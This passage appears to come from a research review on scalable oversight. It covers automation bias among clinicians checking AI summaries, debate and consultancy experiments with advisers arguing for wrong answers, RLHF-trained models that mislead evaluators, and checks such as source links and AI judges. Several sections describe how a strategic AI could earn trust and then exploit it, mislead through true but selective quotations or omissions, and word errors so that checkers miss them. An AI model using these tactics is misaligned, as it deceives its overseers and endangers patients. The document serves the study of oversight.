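The experiment was small, and no real patient could be harmed. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, a smaller share than in Fox and colleagues' audit of AI scribes' notes, where nearly a third of the notes had at least one verified error.

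Clinicians also seem warier of drafts in real use. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting for 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft for 58% of 919 messages, and kept more than 10% of its text in fewer than half of those. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same pattern in other pilots, where clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all that they used. These findings suggest that Biro and colleagues' simulation overstates how often doctors send drafts untouched. They are weaker evidence of how often doctors catch errors, because a doctor can rewrite a reply in her own voice and keep its wrong advice.

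### Wrong advice on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an older radiology study, shows how far experience protects people from wrong advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to give the supposed product some credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

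| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The readers had the image in front of them every time. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, accepts this as evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not as an estimate of how much it does in practice. Real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

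People defer to human experts as well as to machines. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by similar amounts in both cases.

An AI can also mislead people by leaving something out. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the British breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share they detected fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed they looked at those cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This is the closest parallel to an omission in a summary. If a summary leaves out a stomach bleed, the physician may pay less attention to that part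 of the chart than she would without a summary.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that inaccurate AI predictions worsened the treatment decisions of 259 American clinicians. When the researchers withheld those predictions, clinicians stopped overtreating, but they left more patients who needed treatment untreated than clinicians working without AI. Perhaps they found the absence of a prediction reassuring. The effect appeared only in clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before.

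### Judging answers to difficult questions

In the clinical experiments, the checkers were doctors who could have done the work themselves. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew less than the model did. In the first of its two studies, 192 people from a recruitment website each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes, and then answered again. They were not allowed to look anything up. They were told that the assistant was right most of the time but not always. Its direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

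Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. If they had simply accepted its direct answers, they would have scored 75%. Half of the participants first read two arguments from the model, one for each option. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, although they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model's replies happened to support the right answer. In 40, people noticed contradictions in the replies, pieced the answer together from several of them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that was consistently wrong or competent at deception.

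The second study gave people more time and let them check answers against the internet. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain who had done well on a trial task, and each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then searched online for about 20 minutes without using other AI. They estimated how likely each option was before reading the answer, after reading it and after searching. GPT-4 argued for its own answer, which was right 75% of the time, whereas advisers in some other experiments must argue for whichever side the researchers assign. Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

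Freelancers who had the list of questions got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Ten other people, who searched online without seeing any AI answer, also got 73%. Each freelancer spent about 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question, and was no more accurate than someone accepting every answer immediately. The list may not have helped because it was not very good. Experts thought only about 40% of its questions would guide a non-expert well.

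After their research, the freelancers were on average more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

An earlier sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People who could question a model did better than people alone or the model alone, on both MMLU's exam questions and QuALITY's reading test. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that longer ones tended to end in worse answers. Participants averaged 4.52 turns when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. In a replication the gap was wider, with averages of 3.61 and 5.80 turns.

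Recchia and colleagues suggest that a simpler strategy than cross-examining the model explains some of the success: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If they had succeeded by cross-examination, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a person knows the answers to a random 20% of the questions. With the simpler strategy, they will get 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80% right together, even if the person can't judge an argument. If the model improves to 95%, the pair will get 96%, so the person's contribution shrinks from five points to one, and it reaches zero once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer.

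The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. The pattern was also absent from QuALITY, where right and wrong answers took almost exactly the same number of turns.

Clinicians often have information that the software lacks. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scribes' drafts with the final notes for 200 visits at a Californian health system. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medications. Changes of tone or certainty were much rarer. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, to 500 mg. In another, a clinician changed "cramping" to "cramping at night". A doctor could make the first correction from knowing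 the drug and the second from having talked to the patient. The sample contained only drafts that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how many errors they missed.

Both advantages shrink as AI gets stronger. A doctor's medical knowledge stops helping her catch errors once the model's knowledge exceeds hers. Her knowledge of the patient should last longer because it depends on access rather than ability. Even a very capable model has no record of what the patient said in the corridor. But hospitals are giving the software more access, through scribes that transcribe the consultation and summarizers that can process longer charts. Someone who oversees a superhuman research system may have neither advantage from the start, if the system has read everything she has and run the experiments itself. The errors that clinicians catch because they know the patient are therefore weak evidence of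 what such an overseer would catch.

### Why checkers miss errors

People check less when a system has a good track record. Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Checking less is often reasonable, and participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study would have done better if they had deferred to the AI every time. But a checker can't tell from a good track record which answers are wrong.

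This kind of deference occurs whether or not people have a reference to check. The radiologists deferred even though they could see the image, and so did the people in Recchia and colleagues' first study, who had nothing to consult. Deference is also likely to grow as AI becomes more capable than the people checking it, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the belief that a system's judgement is better than one's own among the causes of automation bias. A strategic system could also earn trust on easy cases and exploit it later, much as Dratsch and colleagues did when they made their first ten suggestions correct. Deference should therefore affect overseers of superhuman and strategic AI, although this is an inference from experiments with ordinary systems.

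The effort needed to check AI text against its source depends heavily on the setting. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Checking is laborious even for researchers. Liu and colleagues had a clinician review only 24 pairs of summaries because each pair required a comparison with the full record. In clinical practice, checking AI text may take more time than using it saves. Drafted replies to patients save clinicians about 20 seconds each, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, so a one-minute check would use up the time saved on three messages.

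An overseer with no reference to check the output against would have to produce one, perhaps by solving the problem herself, which she might not be able to do if the system is superhuman. If the errors were strategic, the system could also put them where checking takes the most effort. Clinical findings about search time, such as how many more errors physicians would catch with five extra minutes, are therefore unlikely to carry over, except to superhuman work that people can compare with a readable source.

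There is little evidence that fluent text makes people miss errors, though it is a popular explanation. *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that researchers who analysed more than 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care clinics concluded that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". Sánchez considers it plausible that confident prose makes people trust an AI more than they should, but found no study that tested this directly. People can also be misled without fluent text, since a category alone misled the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

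The data from Small and colleagues suggest one way fluency could matter. The doctors' summaries varied much more in length than the AI drafts, with a standard deviation of 135 words compared with 31. A rushed or confused doctor may write a note that looks rushed or confused, so the reader knows to be careful. If AI drafts all look equally tidy, the reader loses that cue. The same would be true of a superhuman system, and a strategic one could polish its worst work on purpose. A reader with no reference would be more exposed, since she would have little besides the text to judge by. Researchers could test this idea by showing physicians the same errors in polished and in clumsy wording.

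Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can mislead people even when they take the time to check. Recchia and colleagues think their freelancers may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's answer. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences correctly translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The AI's answer began by explaining words that appeared in both options. Anyone who looked those words up would have found that the AI was right about them, but would have learned nothing about which option was correct.

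A checker can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and its arguments have ten steps, exactly one of which is false when the answer is wrong. If a checker tests three steps at random and finds no fault, her confidence should rise to about 81%, because a wrong answer would pass that test 70% of the time. She would find the false step in the other 30% of wrong answers and reject them, so her average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to about 57%. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they must have looked in the wrong places or given too much weight to what they found. Some of what they found may also have been misleading, since GPT-4 could have picked up its mistakes from similar pages.

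People can still fall into confirmation bias when they have the complete source. The physician in the invented case could have searched the chart for apixaban and stopped after reading a few notes that seemed to confirm the summary. The bias can also hide deliberate errors, because a strategic system could surround a false conclusion with true statements that are easy to verify. A larger gap in ability would probably make the problem worse, because the checker could test only the steps she understood.

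People may be biased even if nobody shows them the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues imagine an evaluator who has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. She may expect that it is, because the model has been right about so much else and her employer hopes it is aligned.

### Trained and paid checkers with more time

One could object that these studies tested the wrong people: trainees who had three minutes and freelancers who had a search engine. A company that depended on a powerful AI could instead train specialists, pay them for accuracy and give them a month to check its output.

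*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The physicists who rechecked the answer keys in *TheoPhysEval* found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast imaging decisions with 20 trainee radiologists and found that the more advanced trainees were much less susceptible to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). However, the sample was small, and the trainees read descriptions of images rather than the images.

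Training people about AI may help less than training them in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan, which Sánchez describes in more detail. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult a language model about six cases. For half of them, the model's advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other half. The course did not fully protect them, but since everyone in the trial had taken it, the results can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

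Paying people extra for correct answers has also had little visible effect. Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that automation bias may decrease when people feel accountable for their decisions, and a bonus is a simple way to hold them accountable. Recchia and colleagues offered the last 39 of their freelancers $15 for each correct answer, on top of $17.50 per question, and told them they could take longer than 20 minutes, though few did. These freelancers were about as accurate as the earlier group, and their research still made them more confident in wrong answers. They were not experts in law or surgery, however, so bonuses might still help people who are.

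Experts can also fail by rejecting good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. An overseer who is less capable than the AI can therefore err by accepting its mistakes or by rejecting its correct answers, and training her to be more sceptical could reduce the first kind of error while increasing the second.

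Nobody appears to have given specialists ample time to find seeded errors in AI summaries with the full chart at hand. Researchers could fairly easily extend Small and colleagues' design to do this by planting errors in the drafts and giving different groups of doctors three minutes, thirty minutes or two hours. If the two-hour group found nearly all the errors, that would suggest the failures in hospitals come mostly from lack of time, which would be encouraging for overseers who have both the time and a source to check against.

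Choosing the right people may matter more than paying them. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, ten people searched without any AI answer. Two of them got 89.6% and 87.5% of the questions right, better than all 106 freelancers who saw the AI's answers, while two others got only 50.0% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few to show whether the best two did well because they avoided the AI's answer or because they were unusually good researchers. A company could try to hire people like the best two, but it would need questions whose answers it already knew to identify them.

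## Experiments with advisers that argue for wrong answers

In another group of experiments, a person called the judge has to answer a question about a long text that only an adviser can read. The adviser tries to persuade the judge to choose a wrong answer. A physician would be in much the same position if she had not opened the chart and the summarizer were trying to mislead her.

### How consultancy and debate work

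*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) took science fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Because the stories were invented, judges could not answer from general knowledge. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The researchers picked questions that readers with unlimited time had answered correctly but most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong.

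In a consultancy, a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers. The answer is assigned at random, so half of all consultants argue for the wrong one, and the judge doesn't know whether hers is one of them.

1. The judge reads the question and both answers and records how likely she thinks each one is.
2. The consultant writes up to 1,500 characters in favour of the assigned answer, including up to 500 characters of quotation from the story.
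3. The software highlights word-for-word quotations, so the judge knows that they are genuine.
4. The judge updates her probabilities, then either stops or asks the consultant for another round.

A debate adds a second adviser, who argues for the other answer. The two write their opening statements independently, then take turns and can attack each other's claims. Each can write half as much as the consultant, so the judge has no more to read per round.

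At the end, the judge's score is

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she gave the right answer and t is the number of times she asked to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who gives the wrong answer 95% scores about −4.3, so confident mistakes are expensive.

A highlighted quotation shows only that the words appear in the story. In the invented case, a consultant assigned to argue that the man takes apixaban could accurately quote dozens of old notes. In a debate, the opponent could quote the March discharge note, which records why the team stopped the drug.

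### The early results

Michael and colleagues had 19 people, 12 of them from a university debate team, serve as both advisers and judges. The judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time.

Judges in consultancies did worse than judges in debates even though they saw more of the story, 5.8% of it on average compared with 3.5%. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultancy judges had an average score of −1.24, which is worse than they would have scored by immediately answering 50%. Debate judges averaged −0.89. Debates mostly failed for other reasons. In 46% of those that ended in a mistake, the honest debater had missed important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round.

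The researchers also tested GPT-4 as the adviser and found no clear difference in judges' accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at convincing judges of wrong answers. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made AI advisers more convincing. The adviser wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. On questions about the same kind of story, human judges got 60% right with no adviser, 78% with a consultant and 88% with two debaters. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89% on similar questions. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a finished transcript.

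Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the advisers were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The judge in this part was another language model, GPT-4-Turbo, so it is not a finding about people. The arithmetic would be the same for a human judge, though. If she believes a share *a* of the consultants who argue for the right answer and a share *b* of those who argue for the wrong one, then

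accuracy = ½a + ½(1 − b)

The judge's accuracy falls whenever extra persuasiveness helps a consultant more in arguing for wrong answers than for right ones, and a consultant who always persuaded her would leave her accuracy at 50%. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for right answers, so optimization had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. In debate, both sides improved, and the debater with the right answer gained more. There is little evidence from human judges. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges did somewhat worse with human consultants than with GPT-4, which lied less skilfully, but the difference could be due to chance.

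As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate when it saw only verified quotations, less accurate when it also saw the advisers' arguments, and least accurate when it saw only the arguments.

### Judges who had the text but only three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did let people see the source. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on human approval. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the whole passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. They earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. But they had three minutes to judge each answer, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens.

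The researchers trained the model on a score that imitated human approval, without telling it to mislead. They did this in two versions and compared the model's outputs before and after training. Its answers became hardly more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training. The trained model argued more consistently, invented more convincing evidence and picked out lines from the passage that seemed to support its wrong answers.

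In a second task, computing students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. After the model was trained, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Training had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which selected for errors that the three to five tests students wrote often missed. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which pushed students towards relying on tests.

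In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues had trained the model on stories. The software cut each story off after about 480 tokens, so in at least 86% of examples the model could not have worked out the answer. The system that scored its arguments never saw the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model.

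*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the scoring system to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

The critique does not undermine the finding that people with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. It does greatly weaken the claim that ordinary training produces such a model. But a hospital could accidentally recreate both faults if its summarizer's input limit cut off most of the chart and it tuned the summarizer on ratings from clinicians who had not opened the chart. Training would then create the same incentives.

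### Human judges since 2025

Later studies used newer models and questions about the real world. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, which could cite scientific sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it little, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

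The averages don't show how often judges changed their answers in both directions. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. When a judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge ended with the right answer 74.7% of the time. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they were right, but those who were wrong still talked judges out of the right answer about half the time.

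In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser and recruited 507 people across several set-ups. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and there was no hidden text to quote. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started 10 points lower, so its 16.3-point gain left it 8.8 points ahead of the consultancy group. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other models showed no clear improvement.

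| Study | Evidence the judge received | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments that cited sources | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | 48.8% | 57.6% |

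Debate beat consultancy by about nine or ten points in every study, so the early finding has held up fairly well with newer models. Overall accuracy varied much more across studies and was highest where judges could see verified quotations. Verification may explain part of this variation, but the questions and judges also differed.

People might also learn from experience that an adviser is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students reasoning questions and let them discuss five with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. In the first experiment, the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser was right about the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer,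 and it persuaded 95% of the first group and 61% of the second. The researchers had picked a question that each student felt unsure about, so about 40% might have switched by chance. Even so, the adviser still persuaded some students who had seen it be wrong four times in a row.

Without feedback, students learned nothing useful about the adviser. Jones and colleagues report that, across the four experiments, people with feedback followed consistently right advisers 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Learning which advisers to trust depends on having a reference for the right answer. A hospital can eventually tell clinicians which summaries were wrong, but an overseer of a system whose work nobody can check would be like the students without feedback.

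The students also struggled to tell error from deceit. The researchers had told the consistently wrong adviser to argue for the wrong answer on all four earlier questions. Students with this adviser gave an average rating of 5.7 out of 7 for the likelihood that it had made mistakes, and 5.9 for the likelihood that it had instructions to mislead them.

### AI against expert persuaders

The consultants in the early experiments were student debaters or models from 2023. Current models persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned money for success, in a quiz that paid people for right answers. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. For right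 answers, the figures were 88.6% and 85.1%.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against stronger opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the policy issues and done about eight hours of paid research, but AI still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

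Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

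The study measured policy opinions, so it can't show how often a judge would choose a wrong answer. Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that fading would do little to help an overseer who approves an AI's work the same afternoon. The result also suggests one reason consultancy experiments may understate the danger. Khan and colleagues limited each consultant to 300 words a turn, which left much less opportunity to overwhelm the judge with claims.

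### What an adversarial adviser changes

Dishonest consultants fooled the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues 40% of the time, while the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. The tasks are too different to show that deliberate lies are easier to catch than ordinary errors. One likely reason for the gap is that the judges knew the adviser might be arguing for the wrong answer, while the physicians were editing drafts that mostly looked fine.

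The biggest difference with an adviser who wants to mislead is how much a given check can reveal. If a summarizer makes an honest mistake and cites a note for it, a physician who opens the note may well see that it doesn't support the claim. A misleading adviser will cite notes that do support the false claim, so she will find nothing wrong when she checks them and may become more confident. She needs the evidence that the adviser left out, which a single adviser has no reason to give her.

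Even with access to the source, she can look for that evidence only if she has time. After training, Wen and colleagues' model led evaluators to the wrong judgement 58.5% of the time in one version and 48.2% in the other, even though they had the passage. Khan and colleagues' judges never saw the story and were wrong 22% of the time with one consultant and 12% with two debaters. In both studies, the advice was right about half the time. Khan and colleagues had trained and selected their judges, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, three minutes with the full text seems to have protected people less than a few verified quotations did. The median emergency chart in Patterson and colleagues' study is roughly fifteen times as long as the passages Wen and colleagues used.

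Consultancy also makes the adviser wrong far more often than a useful product would be, and Recchia and colleagues note that other researchers have criticized it as a benchmark. Whether scepticism improves people's accuracy depends on how often the adviser is wrong. With the acceptance rates from the quiz with Claude, people would get about 71% right if the adviser were wrong half the time, compared with 50% if they accepted everything. If the adviser were wrong only one time in twenty, the same people would get about 87% right, compared with 95% if they accepted everything.

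A strategic system could earn trust and exploit it later, but none of these experiments tested that. In most of them, the researchers or a random draw decided when the adviser would argue for a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues let their model choose its own answers but did not test whether it saved its errors for cases that mattered. The closest evidence is from Jones and colleagues. In a small group of 24 students whose adviser had been right four times in a row, 96% accepted a false answer on the fifth question.

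A physician would have two advantages over the judges, who were not clinicians. She can reject a claim because it makes no medical sense, whereas Michael and colleagues chose fiction so that outside knowledge would not help. She can also examine the patient. She would therefore be harder to fool, but she has less time than the judges did and less reason to suspect the software.

Every judge who had to find the right answer received a question and a short list of possible answers, one of them known to be correct. A physician reading a chart summary has no such list, and nothing in the summary would prompt them to ask about a stomach bleed it left out.

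## Which remedies for unread summaries would still work

Hospitals can make summaries faster to check, have another AI do part of the checking, or have someone thoroughly reread a small sample of charts, so physicians don't have to choose between trusting a summary and rereading the whole chart. Researchers have measured several of these remedies on ordinary clinical errors. None of their studies involved work that people couldn't check or a system that was trying to mislead them, so we can only infer from how a remedy works whether it would still help in those cases.

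### Source links and quotations

After the study by Small and colleagues, NYU Langone added source links for every fact in its AI summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The hospital also plans a randomized trial that will give the summarizer to only some clinicians, then compare the two groups' notes and the time they spend on them. The trial should show whether the summarizer is useful, but probably not whether the links help, because every clinician who gets the summaries will presumably get the links too.

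Links can make checking much faster. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about rare diseases and cites medical papers. Its developers estimate that checking the 28 claims in a typical AI answer by hand takes about 70 minutes, and that their citations cut this by 50% to 64%. That leaves 25 to 35 minutes, which is still longer than a 15-minute consultation. A link to a patient's note should be quicker to follow than a citation to a paper. If it cut each check from a minute to ten seconds, the physician in the invented case could check all twenty sentences of her summary in a little over three minutes.

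But a link can lead to the wrong sentence. In the click-to-inspect design by Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, software links each sentence of the summary to a source sentence with a similar meaning. If the summary wrongly says the patient is "on apixaban 5 mg twice daily", the closest match would probably be in one of the many old notes that list apixaban, not in the March note that records stopping it. The physician would click, see the drug and dose in a real note, and become more confident in the false statement.

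A model can also quote its source word for word, which saves the reader a click. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well fourteen models do this. The models had to use four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes to answer 222 synthetic questions, with a verbatim quotation after every claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline. Another model then judged, from the quotation alone, whether it supported every point in the claim. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 70 cases, and the judging model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

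Most models quoted accurately but incompletely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one example, Claude Opus 5 recommended telling a pregnant woman about taking low-dose aspirin from twelve weeks. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but not the twelve-week start.

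When a model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found the missing evidence in most of these cases, which raised the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. Most of the poorly supported claims were therefore probably faithful to the guidelines, but a reader who saw only the quotations could not have told which ones. She might not notice that evidence was missing, since Zhang and colleagues warn that readers often treat the presence of a citation as proof.

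Even a quotation that fully supports a claim can mislead if its source is out of date. Zhang and colleagues make this point about guidelines, and it also applies to the old apixaban notes.

This weakness would be much worse with a strategic system. Software that checks quotations would stop the system from inventing evidence, but it could still choose true quotations that give a false impression, as the consultants did in the story experiments. A physician reading a summary has no opposing debater to quote what the summary left out. Links to the source don't reveal omissions either, because they are attached only to what the summary includes.

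Links should still work for superhuman tasks that have a readable source, such as summarizing every trial of a drug. They may be more useful there, since nobody could find the relevant passage by hand. For a judgement such as whether a new AI is safe, the system could quote the studies it relied on, and people could confirm that the studies exist and report those results. They would still have to decide for themselves whether the results justify the conclusion.

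### AI judges

A hospital could also have a second model, called an AI judge, compare each summary with the chart and report problems. Fox and colleagues measured how well AI judges find errors in consultation notes. Clinicians' own notes had too many errors to use as the standard, so the researchers listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note to match, and made flawed copies with one error each. In the main test, 293 copies left out a fact and 202 added or altered one.

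The researchers tried eight designs for the judge. The designs differed in whether the prompt asked only about unsupported statements or also about missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score out of ten, and whether it was asked once or eight times. The researchers measured how often the judge rated a flawed copy below the repaired note, counting a tie as half, so a judge that guessed would get 0.5.

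The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. A hospital would do worse than these scores suggest, because it can't compare each note with a perfect version. The best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is probably because the judge can look up a false statement in the transcript, while an omission gives it nothing to look up. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that in Biro and colleagues' study of patient messages, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although they caught few of either.

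The judges had to answer without reasoning first, though newer models usually reason before answering. On a smaller set of notes, letting one judge reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A model from another company caught about a fifth of the notes with omissions and raised few false alarms. The omission figures therefore probably understate what a hospital could get from a good current model. But both judges were still much better at finding added or altered content.

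Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a checker that reaches its verdicts without a language model. It splits the summary and the patient's record into short statements, then compares them using fixed tests for numbers, dates, negation and similarity. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, its precision was 0.89 and its recall 0.82, so it produced a fair number of false positives and misses. One advantage of a rule that compares two doses is that argument cannot change its result. However, the checker examines only what the summary contains, and a system that knew the rules could word its errors to get past them.

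Judges can detect some errors without a reference. Fox and colleagues tested their best design on clinical texts in which physicians had marked the errors, with no transcript or chart for comparison. It rated the flawed text below the corrected one 83% of the time, because it had enough medical knowledge to recognize a statement that made no sense. For a superhuman task, the judge would need about as much knowledge as the system it was checking, and people would then have to decide whether to trust the judge.

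A strategic system that knew judges easily find false statements but rarely find omissions could also mislead by leaving things out. It could drop the stomach bleed from the summary and make every remaining sentence true. Even without strategy, training a summarizer on such a judge's scores would reduce false statements but leave most omissions in place.

### Lists of facts to look for

Fox and colleagues caught more omissions with a four-step pipeline that replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" with many small ones.

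1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades how much it would matter if each of the others were missing.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
4. Software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

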